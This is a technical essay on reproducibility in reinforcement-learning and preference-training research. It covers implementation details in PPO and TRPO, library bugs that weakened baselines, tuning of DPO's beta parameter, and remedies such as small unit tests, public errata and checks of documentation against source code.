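The best-controlled evidence predates RLHF for chatbots and comes from simulated robots. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, took three public implementations of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, and ran them with the same settings. These are the average final rewards over five runs on two tasks, in which a simulated body learns to run or hop:

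| Implementation | HalfCheetah (running) | Hopper (hopping) |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

OpenAI Baselines came last on one task and narrowly first on the other, so no implementation was best on both. A researcher testing a new method on HalfCheetah could have made TRPO look more than nine times worse just by picking a different library.

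Chance also affected results. Henderson and colleagues ran the same code ten times with different random seeds, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split in half 126 ways, so an unlucky split is less surprising than the p-value suggests. Still, some papers at the time reported averages of fewer than five runs.

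Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, went further and isolated the details responsible. OpenAI's PPO code contained nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO with and without such additions, using at least 80 agents for each figure:

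| Task | TRPO, plain | PPO, plain | TRPO with additions | PPO with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

In the forms people actually used, PPO had additions and TRPO did not, and PPO beat TRPO on all three tasks. When both had additions, TRPO won on Humanoid by a wide margin. That result may somewhat favor TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of additions but kept OpenAI's standard set for PPO. The benefit of the additions is harder to dispute, since they helped both algorithms on every task.

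"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" also tested PPO without clipping, the rule that many people considered its main innovation. PPO with the extra code-level optimizations but no clipping beat PPO with clipping alone on all three tasks.

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) covered many more choices in over 250,000 experiments. The policy's distribution of actions before training mattered more than expected.

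These effects may differ in size for language models, because the robots' policies were small networks that started from random weights, whereas preference training adjusts a model that can already write. But the experiments show that a detail missing from a paper can matter more than the paper's main idea.

### Reproducing RLHF

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an OpenAI system from 2020 that summarised Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds each, and listed more than 20 details they had to get right.

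Unlike Engstrom and colleagues, they measured the effect of only one detail on the finished model. That detail was reward whitening, which divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries less often when the model was trained with whitening, but those summaries were also shorter. Among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well.

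Another detail on the list is a line that is easy to copy from a tutorial, `tokenizer.pad_token_id = tokenizer.eos_token_id`. It reuses the end-of-text token as the filler that pads short responses to a common length. Training code ignores the filler when computing the loss, so it also ignores the real end of each response, and the model doesn't learn to stop. Huang and colleagues advise against this "common practice". A model that never stops will run into the length limit during reinforcement learning, and Lambert warns in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that regularly cutting off answers makes the reward model's scores unpredictable.

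The four runs of the smallest model show how easily someone could suspect a bug where there is none. All four used the same code and settings, but two drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from their starting point. Although those two did well on the RLHF objective, even after the KL penalty, GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries had no spaces between words. Someone who had trained only one model might have blamed the code or the settings.

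Huang and colleagues also report a typo in the OpenAI paper, though it may not be one. The paper gives the distribution of the reward model's initial weights as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the width of the network, while the code uses a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The two agree if the second number in the paper's notation is the variance, as it often is. But a programmer who read it as the standard deviation would start with weights about 45 times too small in a network of width 2,048.

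Public comparisons of DPO implementations are less careful. *TRL/Original DPO*, a user's short report based on 38 runs, found that the original DPO code worked much better than TRL. But the user ran the original code with 32-bit numbers and TRL with 16-bit numbers and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The code, the numerical precision or LoRA could explain the gap.

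### Two bugs that flattered five methods

The clearest recent case involves mixed-policy methods, which combine imitation of good answers with reinforcement learning in a single stage. Their inventors reported that these methods improved mathematical reasoning more than the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces those gains to two bugs that had weakened the baseline.

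The first bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps developers train models too large for one graphics card. When a user moved the optimiser to the computer's main memory and split batches into micro-batches, DeepSpeed silently dropped some of the micro-batches. TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory inherited the problem. This is worse than the gradient accumulation error that Daniel and Michael Han publicised in 2024, which gave examples the wrong weight but did not drop any. The second bug was in OpenRLHF, which weighted the losses of mini-batches incorrectly.

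Fixing the DeepSpeed bug alone closed most of the gap. With both bugs fixed, the standard sequence beat all five mixed-policy methods on problems like those in training, and matched or beat them on other kinds of problems. This held for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the code and measured the effect. The paper acknowledges that a mixed-policy stage might still help after proper fine-tuning. But a developer who had trusted the published comparisons would have dropped the better method because of a fault in a library that none of the papers was about.

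### Starting scores that were too low

A baseline can also look weak because of how researchers test it. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and compared the starting models' reported scores with official or standardised ones. Most of the papers substantially underreported the starting scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested starting model. Likely causes include the wrong prompt format, code that failed to recognise correct answers, a poor sampling temperature and a limit on output length.

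One of the seven, "Spurious Rewards", reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test after training on random rewards and 28.8 points after training on correct ones. If the true starting score were 15 points higher than reported, the gains would shrink to 6.4 and 13.8 points, and random rewards would give less than half the gain from correct ones instead of about three quarters.

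Chandak and colleagues concede that some of their comparisons aren't entirely fair, because some official scores come from prompts that include worked examples. But they argue that training should beat something as easy as adding examples to a prompt. If it doesn't, it may have taught the model little more than the expected answer format.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found another reason to be suspicious of gains from random rewards. They trained a policy to choose between two options with the same average reward. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, behaved as expected, but GRPO moved the policy towards whichever option it was more likely to choose at the start. If a language model's most likely answer is usually right, a similar drift could raise its score even though the rewards contain no information. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists other surprising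 findings in this area, including the claim that a single training example can work as well as a whole dataset.

Small tests make the effects of these errors harder to measure. The AIME 2024 competition has 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Liu, Chen and colleagues reported a record 43.3% for their Dr. GRPO recipe, which is 13 right answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores on the smaller tests varied by 5 to 15 points. They call these figures standard deviations, but a standard deviation on 30 independent questions can't exceed about 9 points, so the larger ones are probably ranges. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

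In a retest of several 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning, the improvements fell within the range that chance alone produced in the starting model. These were small open models from early 2025, and the leading recipes have since come to rely on reinforcement learning, so the result casts more doubt on the tests than on the method. The same problem affects bug fixes, because a single run of AIME can't show whether a correction worth two points helped.

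### What happens when every method gets a tuned β?

Papers on variants of DPO often report that the new loss beats the old one. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, checked such claims by comparing DPO with seven other methods under the same conditions. They started every method from a fine-tuned model and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each.

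Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, were published without a β, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added β to both. In a summarisation test, tuning it raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4 points, to 87.2%, compared with 91.2% for DPO. With β left at 1, ASFT would have appeared to trail DPO by about 47 points, when the tuned methods differed by 4.

After tuning, the other seven methods all scored between 90.2% and 92.6% on summarisation. A harder test of instruction following, ArenaHard, did separate them when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model:

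| Pairwise methods | Win rate | Pointwise methods | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

Pairwise losses depend on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, while pointwise losses push each response up or down separately. The margin of error is about two points, so the results don't establish an order among the pairwise methods. The gap between the two groups is more convincing, because none of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four would give a larger one. The title's "blur" therefore fits the differences within each group better than the difference between them.

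The study also contains a warning that in some code for these methods, `beta` is the weight on the preference loss relative to the imitation loss, not the β that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned.

The simplest way a poorly chosen β can make a new method look better is by weakening the baseline. In the β-DPO experiments described earlier, DPO won 42% of comparisons on one dataset at β = 0.1 and 33% at β = 0.5. A new method that won 38% would appear to beat DPO by five points if the researcher ran DPO at β = 0.5, but to lose by four at β = 0.1.

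Giving both methods the same β doesn't solve this. Suppose a new loss doubles the log-ratio margin and is otherwise identical to DPO's. At β = 0.05, it is equivalent to DPO at β = 0.1. If 0.1 suits the data better, comparing both methods at 0.05 will make the new loss look better, even though DPO would do equally well at 0.1. Hugging Face's comparison of IPO with other methods had a similar problem until Hugging Face changed how its code added up log-probabilities.

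Unequal tuning effort biases a comparison even when β has no effect. If a researcher tries 24 settings for the new method and one for the baseline, and each score has an independent random error of 0.8 points, the best of the 24 will beat the baseline by about 1.6 points on average. Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided this by searching the same ranges for every method.

In an earlier paper, *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team proposed updating the reference model during training. For their tests on Llama 3 8B, they copied another paper's set-up and used its DPO score, 15.9% on ArenaHard, without rerunning DPO themselves. Their two versions of the new method scored 21.3% and 20.2%. In the later comparison, plain DPO reached 19.0% after tuning, using the same datasets but starting from Llama 3.1 rather than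 Llama 3.

The newer starting model may explain some of that increase, so the later score doesn't refute the method. But the advantage was less consistent where the team ran DPO themselves, at a β they had chosen for it. In one set of dialogue tests, a judge preferred the new method at 2.8 billion parameters (42.4% to 32.4%) and DPO at 6.9 billion (40.6% to 35.0%). The rest were ties.

### Has the inverted account of β spoiled a training run?

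The two research papers from January 2026 that describe β backwards come closest to a documented case of these errors affecting experiments. The mistake shaped the reasoning behind the SP²DPO method in one paper and Pollanen's interpretation of results in the other. Neither paper shows that the researchers would have trained a better model if they had understood β.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the mistake is harmless, because many users never change β and few people write up a disappointing model. Users do ask for help with models that repeat themselves after DPO, but a high learning rate or a missing end-of-text token could also cause the repetition.

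We can still work out what the bad advice would do. Hugging Face's smol course tells readers to lower β if the model becomes repetitive or loses general abilities. In the earlier example, halving β doubled the optimal log-ratio margin but left the reward margin in TRL's log unchanged. A developer who got a worse model and halved β again would loosen the constraint further, and the log would still show little sign of it. But anyone who changed nothing else and read the model's output would probably see it getting worse and start to doubt the advice.

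The course's opposite advice, to raise β when training barely changes the model, might do more damage because its effects are harder to notice. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 would hold the model even closer to the reference without causing an obvious failure. The developer might conclude that DPO doesn't work on this data, then pay for more labels or give up.

### Would a sweep over β prevent the harm?

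These errors arguably matter little to a careful developer. Anyone who trains models at several values of β, tests them all and keeps the best will find a good value without knowing which way β works. The procedure that Gorbatovski and colleagues used would select the same β even for someone who had its effect backwards. This may be one reason confusing documentation has had so little visible effect on published results.

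The argument depends on the sweep including a good value. In the GAW-PO study, standard DPO worked best at a β of around 0.02. A developer who wants a large change in the model, and believes a higher β will produce it, might try only values from 0.1 to 0.5, the range the smol course recommends. The best result would probably come at 0.1. Because that is the edge of the range, the developer ought to test lower values, but would expect them to change the model even less and so would have a reason to stop.

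The sweep also needs a reliable measure of quality. TRL's reward margin includes the factor β, so choosing the run with the widest margin can favour a high β even if the model hasn't improved. Validation loss can also mislead, as Kruzhilov's two runs on UltraFeedback showed. A test of helpfulness alone could miss a loss of general knowledge or safety, both of which a KL constraint is meant to protect.

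Some methods give each preference pair its own β. SP²DPO assigns higher values to pairs with large, clear differences. A sweep can find the best overall scale for those values, but if the rule ranks the pairs in the wrong order, every run will have the same fault.

Cost is the most common obstacle. Testing six values of β with four learning rates takes 24 training runs for one method on one model and dataset. Developers who can't afford that for a large model may tune β on a small one and use the same value for both. But Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models of different sizes drifted by very different amounts at the same β, so the value may need adjusting. The developer then has to decide whether to raise or lower it, perhaps with money for only one more run.

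## What would make documentation of training methods more reliable?

Small tests would probably help most. A maintainer can turn a statement about a setting into a short program that fails if the statement is wrong. For β in DPO, the program needs only two responses, ten labelled pairs and about a second of computing. The statement has to be clear first, because nobody can test a phrase as vague as "the strength of the preference signal". Pinned settings and public errata catch other kinds of error. Most of the evidence concerns checklists and code release, which improve what researchers report but don't show that their claims are true.

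### Describe a setting by its direction and limits

A useful entry for a setting explains what happens when its value increases, what happens at the extremes, and when those statements hold. Cerebras's inherited docstring for β gives a typical range and describes one extreme but omits the effect of increasing β, so readers have to work that out.

The entry also has to refer to a specific formula, because the same letter can have opposite effects in different formulas. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) puts 1/β in front of the KL penalty, so a higher β weakens the penalty and the inverted account is correct for that paper. Yet the paper describes β as controlling "the strength of the KL regularization", which most readers would take to mean that a higher β strengthens the penalty. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), the weight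 on the penalty is τ, and β is the mixing proportion between two models. Even within TRL, `beta` is the weight on an odds-ratio loss in ORPO, while in GKD, a distillation method, it is a number from 0 to 1 that selects the divergence to minimise.

An entry for β in DPO could read:

> `beta` (default 0.1) is the weight on the KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived. As `beta` grows, the trained model approaches the reference model. As it shrinks towards 0, the best policy almost always gives the response with the highest reward, but at exactly 0 the model learns nothing. These statements describe a converged run with the default loss and some disagreement in the labels. Logged reward margins are multiplied by `beta`, so they aren't comparable between runs with different values.

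This entry is several times as long as the current one in TRL, and someone has to keep it up to date. The first two sentences alone could still prevent most of the confusion.

Some developers already write this way. *Euston* (2026), a report on training a model not to go along with false mathematical statements, describes its KL coefficient of 0.001 as low and explains that this gives the policy a lot of freedom to move away from the reference model. For that reason, it treats a test of general abilities as essential. Readers learn what the number does and what to check because of it. Nobody seems to have measured whether descriptions like this lead users to choose better values, although it would be easy to show people different descriptions and ask whether they would raise or lower the coefficient.

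Better wording doesn't stop a writer from confidently giving the wrong direction. That takes a test.

### Run the claim as a test

The test for β uses the example from earlier, in which 80% of labellers prefer response A to response B. The data are ten copies of the pair, eight with A as the chosen response and two with B. The reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5, and the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of A. The program trains this policy with the library's own DPO loss until the gradient is almost zero, then measures the KL divergence from the reference. Theory predicts odds of $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1 in favour of A, which gives these results:

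| β | Final probability of A | Final KL | KL after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The inverted account predicts that the final KL divergence rises with β. It falls, so the inverted sentence fails the test.

The last column shows why the program has to train to convergence. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, the run at β = 0.5 is still further from the reference after 50 steps than the run at β = 0.1.

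Checking only the KL divergence would also miss some faults. If the code swapped chosen and rejected, the policy would favour B as strongly as it should favour A, and with an even reference the KL divergence would be the same, so the program also has to check the probability of A. At β = 0.1 the divergence is close to its maximum, ln 2, so code that reached only half the correct log-ratio margin would still give a divergence of 0.69. Checking the margin itself, which should be 13.9, would expose that error.

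Each loss needs its own expected values. With IPO, the eight pairs pull the margin towards 1/(2β) and the other two pull it towards −1/(2β), so the margin settles at 0.3/β. The KL divergences should then be about 0.50, 0.04 and 0.003. A user who selected IPO but got DPO's numbers would know the library was running the wrong loss.

Researchers already use tests of this kind to check their own theory. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback, describes a test on a problem with 100 possible actions, using 100 million preference pairs generated from two known distributions. The reward function fitted to these pairs matched the paper's formula. As predicted, the best policy at β = 1 was the preferred distribution itself, and a β below 1 exaggerated the difference between the two distributions.

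Teaching material comes close to doing the same. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403* states the effect of β correctly and includes code that readers can run, but the code never trains anything. It computes the loss for one fixed set of log-probabilities at three values of β:

| β | Loss | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The average log-ratio margin is 1.25 in every row, but the reported margin is this value multiplied by β, as in TRL's logs. A short loop that updated the log-probabilities would turn the demonstration into a real test.

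A test can only check a sentence that makes a prediction. The sentence about "preference matching" in EasyDeL's *dpo config* is wrong if the phrase means moving further from the reference model. If it means reproducing the labellers' 80/20 split, the sentence is correct for β up to 1 and wrong above that. The writer would have to choose a meaning before anyone could test the sentence, and making that choice might have exposed the problem.

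### Compare the code's gradient with an exact one

The β test would not catch the errors in GRPO's KL penalty, which come from using a good estimate of the KL divergence as a loss. A programmer can check for these errors by comparing the code's gradient with the exact gradient on a model small enough to list every possible response.

Suppose the policy answers yes 90% of the time and the reference model 50%. The programmer raises and lowers the log-odds of yes by 0.01, computes the KL divergence each time and divides the difference by 0.02. The result is 0.198, the true gradient. The programmer then runs the library's penalty on both answers and averages the two gradients with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. As the earlier table showed, k3 in loss gives 0.400 and k1 in loss gives 0.

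If the policy equals the reference, every version of the penalty has an average gradient of zero, so they all pass the check. At a probability of 0.6, k3 in loss gives a gradient of 0.100 against a true value of 0.097, which passes a test with a 5% tolerance. The check therefore needs at least one policy far from the reference. It also needs responses of two or more tokens, since single-token responses can't show whether the code leaves out a token's effect on later ones.

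Comparing code with the paper is not enough, because both can contain the same mistake. The equation for k3 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sets the KL divergence equal to the value for one sampled token. The two are equal only on average, and their gradients are not equal even on average.

The RLHF Book's lecture on implementation could mislead students in a related way. It defines the per-token KL penalty as the plain log-ratio, which is k1, and subtracts it from the reward in PPO. For GRPO, it adds a variable with the same name, `per_token_kl`, to the loss, and describes the two approaches as having the same goal. A student who carried the PPO definition over to the GRPO loss would add a penalty that does nothing on average. The gradient check would reveal this immediately, but the training run would look normal.

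Developers can catch some bugs without knowing the right formula. Splitting a batch into two, four or eight pieces shouldn't change the gradient, so a test can compare the gradients from each split. Such a test would have caught the gradient accumulation error that lasted from 2021 to 2024, provided the pieces contained different numbers of tokens.

These checks take almost no computing time. It is harder to separate a loss function from a trainer that expects a full language model, a tokeniser and a dataset. Researchers have done this by hand when investigating a suspected error, but libraries would gain more by running the checks automatically whenever someone changes the loss.

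### Publish settings and reference runs

Some errors concern the numbers in a training recipe rather than the method. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* already helps by noting where in each paper a number came from. Its entry for XPO, an online variant of DPO, says that the paper gives no numerical values and that the ones shown are TRL's defaults. Its entry for PPO notes that TRL makes four passes over each batch, while the paper used ten for simulated robots and three for Atari games.

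Notes like these make a mistake easy to find, but someone still has to check for it. *DeepSeekMath* gives its settings in a single paragraph, which would have corrected the index's claim that the paper gives none. Besides the substitutions described earlier, the index's recipe allows responses of up to 32,768 tokens instead of 1,024, so a user trying to reproduce the original GRPO experiment would run a very different one.

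A setting can also be recorded accurately and still not work elsewhere. The best learning rate for IPO in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* was 0.0001, a hundredth of the index's figure, which comes from a bandit problem. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a study of GRPO for theorem proving, took its settings from an earlier paper on the same family of models. Training was unstable at that learning rate, and the researchers had to cut it to a fifth of its original value. So an entry should give the model, task and optimiser with each number.

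*Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) shows how to keep settings and formulas together. Its GRPO table lists no KL penalty and a per-token probability ratio, and refers to the matching equation. A note says that anyone who switches to a ratio for the whole response should update the equation and the table together. The paper also recommends keeping the prompt templates for training and testing fixed, because scores from different templates aren't comparable.

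A published reference run also shows what the settings produced, such as the loss, the KL divergence and some sample responses. *Euston* describes its run as exactly reproducible from the data and the seed, because no other model judged the responses. In practice, a user would also need the same library version and similar hardware.

One run isn't enough for comparison, because the same settings can produce very different amounts of drift, as Huang and colleagues' runs with four seeds showed. A user who matched the settings but not the published curve might look for a bug that wasn't there. Running several seeds would show the normal range, but doing so for a large model is the most expensive remedy here. A small model that trains in an hour would be a reasonable compromise.

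### Checklists and code release

Many journals and conferences ask authors to complete a checklist about their methods. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) cites a review of 943 biomedical articles, which found that mandatory checklists increased reporting of the main methodological information by 65%.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) provides the best evidence from AI. It analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences and compared accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018, before the conferences introduced the checklist. Dodge, Smith and others had checked those 50 by hand for an earlier study. Authors reported eight of ten items more often after the checklist was introduced. The comparison makes the checklist look more effective than it should, because the newer figures are the authors' own claims. Reporting also hardly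 changed over the year the data covered.

Some of those claims were probably false. Submissions that ticked yes for every item had a lower acceptance rate than the overall trend predicted, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of the people submitting them had just clicked through the form. They also cite another conference, NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of authors claimed to have provided code at submission, but the figure was 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked.

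*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) concludes that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". The problem is worse for explanations of training methods, because a wrong explanation can satisfy every item on a checklist. For example, the smol course would pass a checklist that required a description of β, a recommended range and the effect of raising it. A checklist for documentation would have to require a test result or a line of code as evidence.

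Even the statistics about checklists can change as people repeat them. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) reports that over 75% of submissions to the NeurIPS programme included reproducibility materials. Magnusson and colleagues report that 74.4% of final papers had links to code, so the higher figure may originally have described accepted papers rather than submissions.

Releasing code has a clearer benefit. In the data from Magnusson and colleagues, it was the item most strongly associated with reviewers' ratings of reproducibility, although only 46% of submissions claimed to do it. Public code also let researchers find the errors in GRPO's penalty, the division by length in PPO and the dropped micro-batches in DeepSpeed. But those lines were public for months or years before anyone noticed the problems. The tests described above would make checking the code routine.

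There is little evidence on testing documentation itself. *From Guidelines to Practice* notes that several tools score a project's README file (its introductory page), but that researchers have rarely checked whether higher scores go with results that people can reproduce.

### Keep public errata and follow the copies

In *Q&A 2*, Lambert publicly corrects mistakes from the RLHF course. Each main correction shows the old formula, explains the mistake and credits the person who noticed it, usually with a link to the discussion or the change on GitHub. Readers who learned the old version can therefore recognise it, which they can't do when a page changes without notice.

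One correction concerns the derivation of the reward model's loss. The slide maximised the probability of each preference and then switched to its logarithm, which is valid for a single example but not for an average over a dataset. If a reward model gives two observed preferences probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, the same as if both were 0.5. But the average logarithms are −1.20 and −0.69, so the proper loss is lower in the second case. Another correction removes an equals sign between a KL divergence and its value for one sampled token, notation that also appears in *DeepSeekMath*.

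This practice depends on careful readers, and there may not be many. One GitHub user, chrisnota, reported both the problem with the reward model's loss and three inconsistencies in the notation of another chapter. Corrections also reach only people who return to the source. Wolfe fixed the inverted sentence about β after a reader's comment, but anyone who had already copied it would not have known about the correction.

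Authors can't keep track of everyone who copies their text, so the maintainers of derived pages have to help keep them accurate. They could record the exact version they copied, as PyTorch did for torchtune, and run a weekly script that compares it with the latest version. If the original description of β changed, the script would alert a maintainer, who could decide whether the change applied. An author who corrects a mistake can also search for a distinctive phrase from the old text and report the copies, though this misses any that were reworded.

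### Check machine-written pages against the source

Language models can write a page of documentation in seconds, and a script can check much of it just as quickly by comparing the stated defaults and permitted values with the source code. Sometimes the code can also enforce a claim. Hugging Face's DPO documentation warns that certain losses don't work with alternative divergences, and the trainer rejects those combinations.

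Source code doesn't settle every claim. A script could confirm that β defaults to 0.1 in TRL, but confirming that a higher value keeps the model closer to the reference takes the β test. Someone has to read *DeepSeekMath* to confirm that it does specify its settings, because TRL's code can't show that.

Another language model could do some of this checking. Organisers of NeurIPS 2024 tried an assistant that compared authors' checklists with their papers, and *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) used people and language models to assess 168 papers. But that study's checklist records whether information is present, absent or not applicable, so a sentence that gives β's effect backwards would still count as present. A model asked whether the sentence is true may have learned from pages that contain the same mistake. It is safer to have the model turn the sentence into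 a numerical prediction and write a program to test it. A person should still derive the expected numbers, because a model that has learned the mistake could get them backwards.

### Are these remedies realistic?

Volunteers maintain much of this material, and most have more urgent work than testing docstrings. The β test takes perhaps an afternoon to write, but handling corrections is ongoing work. Projects could ask anyone who adds a setting to include a test showing which way it changes the result. The person who understands the setting best would then do the work, though the requirement might put off some contributors. Coding agents make these tests easier to write, and reviewing them is still much easier than finding a wrong sign in a finished model.

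Training methods change quickly, and a library can add one within days of its paper. A rule requiring full tests for every option would either slow this down or be ignored. But most of the confusion concerns a few settings that have hardly changed since 2023. A test based on the DPO objective would still have worked after PyTorch reorganised torchtune, because the correct answer stayed the same when the code moved. New options could include a note that nobody has tested their description yet.

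The most serious objection to small tests is that they can pass while a large run fails. The β test has only two responses, so lowering the probability of one raises the other's, and the test can't show both the chosen and rejected responses becoming less likely. A test with single-token responses can't distinguish code that sums over tokens from code that averages over them. The DeepSpeed bug appeared only when two particular settings were combined, so a test with ordinary settings would have missed it. Ten such on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, too many to test every time the code changes.

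Passing a test with only two responses is limited evidence that a training run will work. A failure is much more informative, because code or an explanation that gives the wrong answer in such a simple case is very unlikely to be right for a language model.

### How to check a tutorial's claim

A reader who finds an important claim about a setting can check it in a few steps:

1. Rewrite the claim as a prediction about something measurable, such as "raising β lowers the final KL divergence". If the claim is too vague for this, don't rely on it.
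2. Find where the same source defines the setting. If β multiplies the KL penalty, a higher β should keep the model closer to the reference. If 1/β multiplies it, the opposite holds.
3. Read the entry for the setting in the documentation of the installed version, then the line of code that uses it. Check that the selected loss is the one the tutorial describes.
4. Run the two-response test at three values, using the library's loss and training until the gradient is close to zero. For a KL penalty, compare gradients at a policy far from the reference.
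5. Train a small language model at two values with everything else unchanged. Measure the KL divergence and read some responses, but don't compare reward margins or losses.
6. If the claim is wrong, report it to the page and to any source it copied, with the sentence and the test result.

The second step takes a minute and is enough to catch most inverted accounts of β.
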